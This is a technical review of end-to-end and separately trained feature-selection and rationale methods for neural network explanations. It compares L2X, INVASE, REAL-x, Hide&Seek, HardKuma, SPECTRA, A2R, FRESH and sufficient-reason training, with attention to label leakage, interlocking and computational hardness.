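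The loss includes a penalty on the average mask value, and its weight grows with the square of the training time. If the penalty is heavy too early, the selector discards features before the predictor has learned to use them. When the weight grew linearly instead, the average F1 over six synthetic tasks fell from 97 to 83. F1 combines the share of relevant features that a system finds with the share of its selections that are relevant.

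### The cost of a fixed count

L2X's fixed number of selected features comes from the number of draws, k, which gradient descent cannot adjust. Chen and colleagues leave the choice of k to the user.

Syn4, one of the synthetic tasks, shows how selecting the same number of features, k, for every input causes errors. It has eleven independent, normally distributed features. The label depends on X₁ and X₂ if X₁₁ is negative, and on X₃ to X₆ otherwise. X₁₁ always matters too, so half the inputs have three relevant features and half have five. With k = 5, even a perfect selector would have to add two irrelevant features to half of its explanations, so on average 20% of its selections would be false. With k = 3, it could avoid false selections but would find, on average, only 80% of each input's relevant features.

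L2X did much worse than this in the experiments of Ellinson and colleagues. With k = 5 and 10,000 training examples, it found 44% of the relevant features, and 65% of its selections were false. Having to select a fixed number of features can't be the main reason, because in another task, Syn1, every input has exactly two relevant features and k was 2, yet L2X found only 30% of them. With a million examples, it found all of them on Syn1 and 83% on Syn4, where 32% of its selections were false. But 10,000 examples may also have been enough with better settings. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on that many examples of Syn4, with k = 4, and it found 78.5% of the relevant features, with 22% of its selections false.

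*Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) presents an end-to-end differentiable image classifier developed as an alternative to L2X. It lets the number of selected features vary, as Hide&Seek does, whereas Ji and colleagues write the whole family of subset-sampling methods with a fixed number K. The classifier scores each position in a grid of image features, replaces every positive score with zero, and applies a softmax. Every position that scored zero or higher then gets the same, largest weight. After training, the classifier selects exactly those positions, however many there are.

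This network classified handwritten 3s and 8s with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the same network without the selection. Chen and colleagues had reported 95.8% for L2X with k = 4. The two selections are not equivalent, because Baumhauer and colleagues select positions after several layers of processing, when each position already contains information from the pixels around it. Their method failed when they added a summary of the whole image to every score. The network learned scores of around −1,000, and the final selection shrank to a single position.

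If the number of selected features can vary between predictions, a penalty on that number replaces the fixed count k, and the penalty's weight, λ, is hard to choose. When Ellinson and colleagues tested INVASE with 100 features, the λ that seemed best in tuning gave an F1 of 0 on Syn1, while half that value gave 100. INVASE doesn't use end-to-end differentiation, so a relaxation didn't cause this difficulty.

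### How a mask can give away the answer

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to classify handwritten digits with k = 1, so the predictor received only one pixel of each image. It was still 96% accurate, although one pixel's value cannot distinguish ten digits. The selector had learned to identify the digit from the whole image and encode it in the position of the pixel it selected, and the predictor had learned to decode that position. The selected pixel therefore does not show which parts of the image determined the prediction.

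The training loss favours this solution. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, a selector trained jointly with a predictor, under a penalty on the number of features selected, will select at most one feature at the optimum. With 784-pixel images and ten classes, for example, the selector can signal each class by selecting a different pixel.

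EVAL-X is a separate predictor designed to detect such codes. It is trained on random masks and then tested on the selector's choices. L2X's accuracy on the digits fell from 96% to 11.4%, about what guessing would achieve. INVASE fell from 93.1% to 50.3%, and REAL-x from 93.8% to 86.7%.

Leakage can also be harder to notice. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales otherwise. They call temperature a switch feature because it matters only whether it is below 20°C. Temperature is relevant every day, but if the system replaces a removed feature with 0, the selector can remove temperature on every warm day and the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm". The predictions stay as good and the penalty falls, but the explanation omits temperature on warm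 days.

The selector does best to use this trick on the more common kind of day. If 70% of days are warm, it can leave out the temperature 70% of the time without losing accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues prove that the selector can omit any switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most likely range. In Syn4 and two similar tasks, the switch is X₁₁, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the selector can omit it 50% of the time.

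The selector may omit the switch feature for fewer than 50% of inputs, because gradient descent may not find the trick, but it may also omit it for more. In the café, hot chocolate appears only on cold days, so the selected sales figures already reveal the weather and the selector could omit the temperature every day. Jethani and colleagues had earlier proved that joint training favours this omission when each branch uses a different set of features, as in the synthetic tasks. In their experiments, INVASE included the switch feature for only 38% to 47% of inputs. With slightly correlated features, Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE included it for an average of 6% of inputs over three runs.

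### Joint training as the source of leakage

L2X and INVASE both leak, although L2X is end-to-end differentiable and INVASE is not. Jethani and colleagues tested the cause more directly with BASE-x, which has the same gradient estimator and size penalty as REAL-x but trains the predictor on the selector's own masks. REAL-x included the switch feature for every input in all three tasks, while BASE-x included it for 35%, 25% and 27% of inputs. Since the estimator was the same, the difference must come from letting the predictor adapt to the selector.

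Two radiologists ranked the four systems' explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-x ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-x at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

Separate training has its own drawbacks. A random mask on a 784-pixel image almost always keeps between 350 and 434 pixels, so the predictor is almost never trained on the small selections that make good explanations. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that this is why REAL-x predicts less accurately when its selections are very sparse. REAL-x also replaces removed features with a constant, and Senetaire and colleagues found that its performance depended heavily on the choice of constant. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant that never occurs in the data, but Senetaire and colleagues found that constants outside the data's usual range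 worked far worse than those inside it.

There is also disagreement about whether REAL-x prevents leakage. Jethani and colleagues argue that a predictor cannot decode information hidden in the selector's masks if it never learned from them. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, reply that the underlying problem remains. They define leakage by the selector alone. A selection leaks if knowing that the selector chose these features changes the probability of a label beyond what the features' values imply. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* also uses this kind of conditional dependence to define the problem. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids leakage, both about the label and about the hidden features, only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the selected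 features.

A small example supports them. Let the label be the majority of three fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. A predictor shown a single 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 75%, and a predictor trained on random masks will learn this. But the selector sees all three flips and can always show one that agrees with the majority. The predictor then always favours the right label, so it is 100% accurate, although one flip chosen without looking at the others would allow only 75%. The extra accuracy comes from the selector using the answer to choose the flip, not from the predictor learning a code. With natural logarithms and λ between 0.29 and 0.41, this solution scores better on REAL-x's objective than showing two flips or none. EVAL-X would not detect the problem, because it trains in the same way as REAL-x's predictor and would also be right every time.

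Oosterhuis and colleagues know of no earlier method that meets their condition. Their own method, sequential unmasking without reversion, starts with all features hidden. At each step, it uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop or which feature to reveal next, and it can't hide a feature again. For the three coin flips, it could reveal two and then the third only if they disagree, which takes 2.5 flips on average. The explanation is longer, but its choice of flips contains no hidden information. However, the selector can't search the whole input for the most informative feature, a limitation that would remain even if discrete choices had perfect gradients.

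### Hide&Seek's results

Hide&Seek trains its two networks jointly, so it has to prevent leakage in another way. It replaces removed features with random values, which leaves the predictor no constant such as 0 to recognise. Senetaire and colleagues had already used random replacements with binary masks. In one test, they placed a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing. The task was to identify the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing was an error. Random replacements produced fewer of these errors than a constant, but the two performed about equally well on photographs of smiling faces.

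Ellinson and colleagues compared the systems on six synthetic tasks, with 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. Syn1 to Syn3 use the same relevant features for every input, while Syn4 to Syn6 switch between those three tasks depending on X₁₁. The table shows the median of 20 runs. The first figure in each cell is the true positive rate, the percentage of relevant features that the system selected. The second is the false discovery rate, the percentage of selected features that were irrelevant.

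| Task | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-x | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 30 / 70 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 75 / 25 |
| Syn3 | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 43 / 57 |
| Syn4 | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 44 / 65 |
| Syn5 | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 53 / 57 |
| Syn6 | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 53 / 47 |

On the three switching tasks, INVASE identified the switch feature, X₁₁, for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%, close to the 50% that the simple trick would give. The median for Hide&Seek was 100%, and REAL-x found the switch every time. Leakage explains nearly all of INVASE's missed features. When Ellinson and colleagues added X₁₁ to the explanations that lacked it, INVASE's true positive rate rose to at least 99.8% on all three tasks.

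The run times, from 3 seconds for L2X to 79 minutes for INVASE, depend on the training settings as well as the size of the networks. Hide&Seek made 500 passes through the data and updated its parameters once per pass. REAL-x also made 500 passes, but in batches of 1,000, so it updated its parameters ten times as often. INVASE trained for 10,000 epochs. The run times are therefore weak evidence of how much time differentiability itself saves.

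Results were more mixed on real data with correlated features. Ellinson and colleagues labeled records of credit card customers using the same six formulas, with age as the switch. Hide&Seek had the highest F1 on all three switching tasks, with 74, 81 and 71, against 57, 74 and 62 for INVASE. But with the Syn2 labels, Hide&Seek had an F1 of 67 and INVASE had 100. Hide&Seek found only 67% of the relevant features, and 26% of the features it selected were irrelevant. With 100 independent features, INVASE was also better on Syn6, with an F1 of 84 against 70, but worse on Syn4 and Syn5.

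The four features in the Syn2 formula are bills from consecutive months, going by the order in which Ellinson and colleagues list them. A customer's bills are usually similar from month to month, so a selector can drop one of the four, or pick a neighbouring month instead, with little loss of accuracy. This may be why Hide&Seek did badly at finding the four features, but INVASE could have made the same substitutions and still found all four. Hide&Seek still predicted the Syn2 labels better than INVASE, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.885 against 0.863 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). It may have predicted well from neighbouring bills, or it may have received information from features that it did not count as selected.

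### What gets through a soft mask

The second possibility follows from the blend. Suppose that x and x̂ are independent standard normal variables and that m = 0.3. The feature counts as unselected, but the predictor receives z = 0.3x + 0.7x̂, whose correlation with x is

0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.39.

If x is a switch feature with its threshold at zero, z is on the same side as x 63% of the time, compared with 50% for pure noise. At m = 0.49, just below the cut-off, the correlation between x and z is 0.69, and they are on the same side 74% of the time. The penalty is higher for such values of m than for 0, but it rises evenly with m, so it does not specifically push masks away from the middle.

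Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if z has the same distribution as the original input, since the predictor then can't distinguish real values from replacements. They show that the distributions match for binary masks if the replacements are drawn from the distribution of the hidden features given the selected ones. Hide&Seek uses soft masks and draws each feature's replacement separately. With m = 0.3, the variance of z is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 and the variance of x is 1, so the distributions differ even when the features are independent. When features are correlated, separate draws can also produce unlikely combinations, such as a very large bill between two tiny ones, which a predictor could learn to recognise.

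The proof also treats the set of selected features as fixed, although the selector chooses it after seeing the input. In the café, suppose that half the days are warm, that temperature is independent of the sales figures, and that the selector hides the temperature only on warm days. The predictor then sees the true temperature on cold days and a random one on warm days. Since the random one is cold half the time, the predictor sees a cold temperature on 75% of days, although only 50% are cold. The distribution has changed even with a binary mask and correct random draws. A warm value proves that the day is warm, but a cold value leaves a one-in-three chance that it is. With a constant replacement, the predictor could always have identified warm days from the temperature alone. Random replacement makes the selector's choice a less reliable signal, but the predictor can still learn from it.

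The cost seems to have been high enough in the tests. When Ellinson and colleagues raised the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9, Hide&Seek still identified the switch for at least 99.4% of inputs. They also tried knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations in the data and come closer to what the proof requires. These did no better than separate draws, and on Syn6 they reduced the true positive rate from 98% to 89%. But the tests only count which masks exceed 0.5, so they don't measure how much the predictor learns from masks below that threshold.

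Rounding every mask to 0 or 1 and measuring the accuracy again would show how much the predictions depend on features that the explanation leaves out. This discretisation gap comes from the blend that makes Hide&Seek differentiable. The binary masks of Senetaire and colleagues avoid this gap and still allow random replacements, but they bring back the need for a gradient estimator.

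## Choosing the words that justify a classification

When the input is text, the features are its words, and a good explanation is usually a few phrases that make sense on their own. Researchers call this selection a rationale. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the standard design. Its selector gives each word a probability and draws a hard mask, as INVASE does for features, and learns only from the labels.

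For a sampled mask z, where z_t is 1 if the mask keeps word t, the loss is

(prediction error)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The first penalty counts the selected words, and the second counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours unbroken phrases. The masks 0111000 and 0101010 both select three words, but the first has two switches and the second has six. The main experiment sets λ₂ = 2λ₁, so their total penalties are 7λ₁ and 15λ₁.

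The beer reviews in that experiment averaged 145 words, and a review of that length has 2^145 possible masks, so Lei and colleagues sampled a few masks at a time and trained the selector with REINFORCE. This estimator does not differentiate through the mask, so a designer could penalise any property of a selection that a program can measure, such as the lack of a verb. The design allows any form of word selection, but its gradient is noisy.

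The reviewers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. To check the rationales, Lei and colleagues used about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the aspect that each sentence discussed. Of the words selected for appearance, 96% were in sentences about appearance. The corresponding figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A model with soft attention weights reached 81%, 88% and 65%. The measure is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts as correct, including words such as "the".

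### Why training often fails

REINFORCE gives only a weak signal about any single word, because the loss depends on the whole mask. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, point out that a strong span penalty easily outweighs this signal. The selector then keeps every word or none, since neither mask has any switches between kept and dropped words to penalize. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, saw this collapse so often that they cut all rationales to a fixed length before comparing systems.

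A second problem, interlocking, would remain even with a perfect gradient. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a text of two sentences, of which the first is more informative. A predictor trained on sentence 1 has a loss of 1 on sentence 1 and 20 on sentence 2. A predictor trained on sentence 2 has a loss of 10 on sentence 1 and 2 on sentence 2. If the selector shows sentence 1 with probability p, the expected loss is 20 − 19p for the first predictor and 2 + 8p for the second.

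If training always moves to the better of these two predictors, the loss starts at 2 when p = 0, rises to 7.3 at p = 2/3 and then falls to 1 at p = 1. A selector that starts at p = 0 will stay there, because every small step towards the better sentence increases the loss. The general proof uses the same idea. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities, and the minimum of linear functions is concave, so it can have a local minimum at each corner.

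Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, attribute the trap more to the discrete mask, which may stay the same for many training steps while the predictor adapts to it. That would make the trap harder to escape, but the trap also occurs with the loss above, which is smooth in p, because the predictor trains only on what the selector currently selects.

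The third problem comes from a design choice. The selector produces one rationale per text, whatever the class, so if a scientific abstract addresses two hypotheses, the reader can't tell which of the selected words support which hypothesis.

### Masks that can be exactly zero

Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, trained this design with Gumbel-softmax, whose weights come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted masks that do. For each word, their selector outputs two numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution between 0 and 1. The mask value h comes from a uniform random number u in three steps:

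k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), t = −0.1 + 1.2k, h = min(1, max(0, t)).

The second step stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the third clips the result to between 0 and 1. With a = b = 0.5, about 16% of draws are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. Clipping is continuous, so the gradient with respect to a and b is unbiased, but only draws strictly between 0 and 1 pass on the gradient of the prediction loss.

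This distribution, called HardKuma, also gives formulas for the expected number of selected words and switches. The designer can set a target, such as 10% of the text, and training adjusts the weight of the penalty to reach it. The designer can therefore control length and favor unbroken phrases, but only on average, so a particular rationale may be longer or more broken.

After training, HardKuma gives each word a 0, a 1 or a value in between, whichever is most likely. The predictor may therefore receive a weakened version of a word that the reader sees in full, but it never receives a word that the reader doesn't see. On the beer reviews, 98%, 97% and 90% of the words HardKuma selected were in the right sentences, compared with 95%, 95% and 81% for a reimplementation of the REINFORCE model that selected the same share of words.

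The straight-through estimator keeps the mask hard in the forward pass, so the mask can follow an exact rule, such as keeping the ten highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring run of ten words. CAR, a 2019 system by Chang and colleagues described by Brinner and Zarrieß, uses this estimator and produces a separate rationale for each class.

### A budget inside the network

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, put the constraints into a differentiable layer, so they need neither sampling nor a gradient estimator. The layer comes from *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020). Given a score s_i for each word, it finds the mask values between 0 and 1 that maximise

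Σ s_i z_i + Σ r_i z_i z_{i+1} − ½ Σ z_i², with Σ z_i ≤ B.

B is the budget, and a positive r_i rewards selecting two neighbouring words. Without the squared term, the best mask would normally consist of 0s and 1s and would jump from one selection to another as the scores changed.

Suppose that B = 2, every r_i is 0 and four words have the scores 2.0, 1.3, 0.9 and −0.5. The layer returns the mask 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0. If the third score rises to 1.0, the two middle values change to 0.65 and 0.35, so the layer provides a gradient for training. But three words receive nonzero weight although the budget is two, because the relaxed budget limits the total weight, not the number of words.

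SPECTRA can set a budget for each text, which HardKuma can't, and encourage contiguity at the same time. The layer also accepts other rules, for example that each word in one sentence may match at most one word in another. However, the computer must be able to find the highest-scoring selection under each rule efficiently. For a budget with contiguity, the time this takes grows with the length of the text multiplied by the budget. Harder rules might require too much computation to be practical, regardless of their gradients.

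SPECTRA's main benefit was stability. Over five runs on beer reviews, its rationales matched human ones with an average F1 of 61 and a range of 56 to 68. HardKuma averaged 37, but its runs ranged from 0, where it selected nothing, to 90. On hotel reviews, HardKuma scored higher, with 52 to SPECTRA's 37. Differentiability alone didn't ensure stability. Fusedmax, a differentiable attention method without a budget, kept between 14% and 100% of the words on one dataset, depending on the random seed.

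Strictly limiting the length of an explanation can reduce accuracy. In one task, a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it could see the first sentence only through the words matched with the second. With at most four matches, its F1 was 82, compared with 85 without that limit.

### A second predictor with soft weights

Exact zeros can bring interlocking back, even in a differentiable model. Yu and colleagues argue that this happens with sparse attention, because a predictor can't learn to use sentences that always have a weight of zero. Their system, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text with soft weights. The original predictor receives only the words with the highest weights, a fixed q% of the text.

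The selector learns from the soft predictor's loss and from a penalty on disagreement between the two predictors. No gradient from the hard predictor's loss reaches the selector. After training, only the hard predictor is used. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the soft loss is convex and so has no poor local minimum. But its minimum may give more weight to the worse sentence, because the soft predictor does better with both sentences as input. The disagreement penalty is meant to counter this.

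A2R fixes the length of the selected text exactly but has no rule of its own to keep the selected words together. It selected whole sentences from the beer reviews, and for film reviews Yu and colleagues added penalties for length and for breaks in the selection.

To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues first trained the hard predictor on only the opening sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance. After 20 rounds of this, A2R's rationales for smell reached an F1 of 46, compared with 11 for the REINFORCE design. For palate, A2R scored 45.5 against 5.5 after 10 rounds, but both scored 0.6 after 20. The soft model on its own also failed there, possibly because its gradients had become too small. In ordinary training, A2R improved the F1 by 7 points for palate, 4 for smell and almost nothing for appearance, where interlocking had not been a serious problem. *Interlock-Free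 Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R can't guarantee an escape from interlocking and that the weight on its disagreement penalty has to be tuned, although Yu and colleagues got reasonable results with any weight from 0.1 to 2.

### Giving up the joint gradient

Jain and colleagues tested whether good rationales require end-to-end differentiability by building a system, FRESH, from separately trained parts. A first classifier, based on the language model BERT, learns to predict the label from the full text. Its attention weights or gradients give each word an importance score, and a simple rule keeps either the k highest-scoring words or the best-scoring run of k words. A new classifier then trains only on these extracts, and no gradient from its loss reaches the part that selected them.

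The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier. The rationale is faithful to the second classifier in the sense that no other words were available to that classifier. FRESH can also require the rationale to be an exact length and an unbroken passage, or to follow any other rule, because no gradient has to pass through the rule.

The table shows the average F1 over several runs, using the better selection rule for each system. Jain and colleagues gave the REINFORCE design the same kind of language model and the same rationale length.

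| Task (share of text kept) | Full text | FRESH | REINFORCE design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (20%) | 90 | 81 | 74 |
| Topics of news articles (20%) | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| Results of clinical trials (10%) | 73 | 68 | 53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (30%) | 95 | 94 | 87 |
| Answers to questions about a passage (20%) | 68 | 67 | 64 |

FRESH was better on four of the five tasks and more consistent. On single sentences, its runs scored between 80 and 82, while those of the REINFORCE design scored between 47 and 84. Joint training can therefore find good solutions, but it does so unreliably. HardKuma did worse than both, but Jain and colleagues did not tune its settings.

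People also classified texts from the extracts alone. With unbroken extracts from FRESH, they judged 92% of film reviews correctly, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length. On the question-answering task, they were correct 69% of the time with FRESH extracts, 65% with random passages and 87% with passages chosen by people. The extracts were good enough for a classifier, but on this harder task they helped people little more than random passages did. People found unbroken passages easier to read, which suggests that giving up contiguity has a real drawback.

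FRESH trains its two classifiers separately, so it depends on the first classifier's scores. Ruggeri and Signorelli object that nothing the second classifier learns can improve the selection. Their alternative, GenSPP, uses the predictor's results to guide the selector without a gradient. It starts with a population of random selectors, trains a new predictor for each, and scores the pairs on accuracy and on how short and unbroken the rationales are. It then recombines and randomly changes the better selectors and repeats the process.

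On artificial strings, GenSPP's selections matched the correct characters with an F1 of 76, against 66 for the best of four gradient-trained systems. On posts labelled for hate speech, its selections again matched better, with an F1 of 43 against 36, but its classification F1 was lower, at 70 against 74. A run took 78 minutes instead of about 4, even though the posts had at most 30 tokens. The better match on these posts also calls for some caution, because GenSPP learned to select nothing in harmless posts, so the predictor can recognise them from the empty rationale alone, which is a form of leakage.

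### One model, one mask per class

Brinner and Zarrieß return to end-to-end differentiability but drop the requirement that the predictor receive only the rationale. Their rationalized transformer predictor is a single model that takes the full text and outputs class probabilities and a soft mask for each class. It learns to classify from the full text, like any classifier.

To train the masks, it creates two altered texts for each correct class c. If x is a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), m is its mask value for that class and b is the embedding of the padding token, the altered embeddings are

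x^c = m x + (1 − m) b and x̄^c = (1 − m) x + m b.

The first text keeps what the mask marks as important, and the second text, called the complement, keeps the rest. The model then classifies both in a second pass. The loss rewards the right answer on the first text and penalises any probability for class c above a small threshold on the complement. This penalty stops the mask from leaving out evidence that also supports the class. The gradient from the second pass flows back to the mask but does not update the classifier, so the classifier does not learn to do better on altered texts.

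Contiguity comes from the formula for the mask. For each word i, the model outputs a strength w_i and a width σ_i, and the mask value of word j is

m_j = sigmoid(Σ_i w_i · exp(−d(i, j)²/σ_i)),

where d is the distance in words. With w = 4 and σ = 3, a word adds 4 to its own total, 2.9 to each neighbour's, 1.1 at a distance of two and 0.2 at a distance of three. A penalty keeps σ close to 3, which makes long smooth stretches easy to produce, and another penalty keeps the average mask value low. Neither sets a firm limit, so the method can express a preference for short passages but not a budget.

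Brinner and Zarrieß tested it on film reviews and on INAS, a collection of 954 scientific abstracts labelled with ten hypotheses from invasion biology. Each cell below gives the INAS result first and the film result second. Word and passage overlap measure how closely the rationales match human ones. Sufficiency is the average fall in the correct class's probability when only the top-scoring words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the average fall when those words are removed, so higher is better.

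| Method | Classification F1 | Word overlap | Passage overlap | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalized transformer | 0.777 / 0.975 | 0.416 / 0.544 | 0.194 / 0.195 | 0.088 / −0.029 | 0.697 / 0.851 |
| Selector and predictor, REINFORCE | 0.753 / 0.930 | 0.270 / 0.508 | 0.007 / 0.066 | −0.052 / −0.024 | 0.367 / 0.210 |
| A2R | 0.654 / 0.955 | 0.264 / 0.486 | 0.008 / 0.046 | 0.128 / 0.109 | 0.338 / 0.320 |
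| Ordinary classifier, post-hoc Shapley values | 0.776 / 0.965 | 0.320 / 0.426 | 0.009 / 0.020 | −0.012 / −0.029 | 0.587 / 0.827 |
| Trained on human rationales | 0.730 / 0.980 | 0.509 / 0.626 | 0.257 / 0.169 | 0.005 / 0.001 | 0.396 / 0.638 |

The model classified as well as an ordinary classifier and selected passages like those people chose far more often than the older rationale systems did. CAR, the other system with a rationale per class, had a passage overlap of 0.133 on INAS but only 0.013 on films. The comprehensiveness scores are less surprising, since the complement loss trains the model for nearly what they measure. The model never trained on human rationales, but it had some indirect help from them, because Brinner and Zarrieß chose which version to keep by its agreement with those rationales on separate validation texts.

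### What the padding blend lets through

Hide&Seek blends removed features with random values, which obscure the original. The padding embedding b, by contrast, is always the same, so the original embedding x can be recovered from the blended embedding x^c: x = (x^c − (1 − m)b)/m. A word with a mask value of 0.01 contributes little to the blend, but all its information is still there. Even without knowing m, a network could identify the word from the direction in which the blended embedding differs from b.

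Brinner and Zarrieß reply that the classifier never trains on blended texts, so nothing in its training encourages it to read faint words. This answers the usual concern about leakage, in which the predictor learns the selector's code, but it leaves open how the classifier reacts to embeddings halfway between a word and padding, which are absent from its training. The masks are trained on those reactions and could come to exploit accidental ones. Brinner and Zarrieß acknowledge that optimising inputs in this way can produce artefacts, and they expect training on many texts to average most of them out.

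The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests are reassuring because they remove words completely. On film reviews, the top-scoring words alone supported the prediction slightly better than the full text did. On INAS, the probability of the correct class fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, so the scores worked less well as a hard selection there.

Readers also learn less from a soft score than from a quoted passage. If "not" scores 0.4 and "funny" scores 0.9, it is unclear whether the rationale is "funny" or "not funny". This question doesn't arise for the overlap figures in the table because they were computed by selecting as many words as the human annotators had marked, a number that an ordinary reader wouldn't have. A reader could choose a cut-off, but the model did not make its prediction from the resulting passage.

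The greater loss is the guarantee that the predictor used only the words in the rationale. In FRESH and the REINFORCE design, the predictor receives no other words. The rationalized transformer processes the whole text, so a word with a score near zero may still have affected the prediction. SPECTRA is end-to-end differentiable and can give words a weight of exactly zero, so differentiability does not require giving up the guarantee. Brinner and Zarrieß gave it up to avoid interlocking and to keep the accuracy of a classifier that processes the whole text.

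## The smallest set of features that fixes a prediction

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values, if held fixed, guarantee that the prediction stays the same when the other features change in some specified way. A mask or a rationale shows which features a selector chose, but it does not come with this guarantee. The whole input is always a sufficient reason, so the aim is to find the smallest one.

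### Three versions of sufficiency

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a job and either a guarantor or no debts. One applicant has a job, a guarantor and debts, and gets the loan. Which of these facts were enough for approval depends on what values may replace the others. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) distinguish three versions of sufficiency in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*.

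A baseline sufficient reason preserves the prediction when every other feature takes a fixed value, here "no". A probabilistic one preserves it with probability at least 1 − δ when the other features take random values. A robust one preserves it whatever values the others take. For images, the robust version usually limits each pixel to within ±ε of its original value.

| Facts held fixed | Decision if the others are "no" | Share of all combinations approved |
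|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | 37.5% |
| Job | Approved | 75% |
| Guarantor | Rejected | 50% |
| Debts | Rejected | 25% |
| Job and guarantor | Approved | 100% |
| Job and debts | Rejected | 50% |
| Guarantor and debts | Rejected | 50% |

The smallest baseline sufficient reason is the job alone. The smallest robust one is the job and the guarantor, the only pair that secures approval in every case. In the probabilistic version, the job is enough if the allowed failure rate is 25%, but at 5% the guarantor is needed too. The table also shows that adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. The job suffices under the baseline, but the job and the debts together do not, because fixing the debts restores what the baseline had removed. This cannot happen in the robust version, where fixing another feature only leaves fewer cases to cover.

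### How hard the smallest set is to find

With n features there are 2^n sets to consider. Bassan and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can determine for every network with rectifiers whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists.

The baseline version is NP-complete. One run of the network checks a proposed set, but no known method finds the smallest set quickly for every network. The probabilistic version is NP^PP-hard, because even checking one set requires working out what share of the possible replacements preserve the prediction. The robust version is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, because the prediction must stay the same under every possible replacement, and checking this for even one set is a hard search. Most complexity theorists believe that the probabilistic and robust versions are harder than any NP-complete problem.

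Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard in general. In the robust version, guaranteeing a set within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. In the other two versions, guaranteeing a factor slightly below n is NP-hard, even though returning the whole input does almost as well.

The published proof of this last result has a flaw in the baseline case. It converts a graph into a network in which the features to keep are the points outside a clique, a group of points that are all linked to each other. Finding a clique of nearly the largest size is hard, but that doesn't make it hard to approximate the smallest set of leftover points, since a simple algorithm finds one at most twice the smallest size. The theorem is still true, and a small change to another of the paper's proofs establishes it. The changed proof starts with a logical formula with m variables, adds a very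 large number of dummy features, and uses a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every feature is 1. The input is all 1s and the baseline is all 0s. If some assignment makes the formula true, keeping at most m features is enough to fix the prediction. Otherwise, every feature must be kept. Even a rough approximation of the smallest number of features would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

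These results describe the worst case, so the problem may be much easier for a particular network. They also don't depend on gradients. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

### Training a network to output the set

Bassan and colleagues' method, sufficient subset training (SST), gives a network two outputs that share hidden layers. One is the usual prediction, and the other uses a sigmoid to give every feature a score between 0 and 1. The features that score at least 0.5 form the set S. The network then processes a second input, which keeps the features in S and replaces the others.

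Training minimises the sum of three losses. The prediction loss compares the first prediction with the true label. The faithfulness loss compares the prediction for the second input with the class the network predicted the first time. The cardinality loss is the sum of the scores, multiplied by a small weight ξ.

The values that replace the unselected features depend on the version of sufficiency. Baseline training uses a fixed value, such as black pixels or BERT's token for a missing word. Probabilistic training draws random values. Robust training uses an adversarial attack. The attack starts at a random point in the allowed region and changes the unselected features in small steps, each in the direction that increases the prediction loss.

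The threshold blocks the gradient of the faithfulness loss, as any hard gate does. Bassan and colleagues specify no gradient estimator for this step in the paper or its appendices. Taken literally, their formulas allow the scores to change in only two ways. The cardinality loss pushes every score down, whether or not the feature matters. The other two losses change the shared hidden layers, which shifts the scores as a side effect. Meanwhile, the predictor learns to predict from whatever features are still above the threshold.

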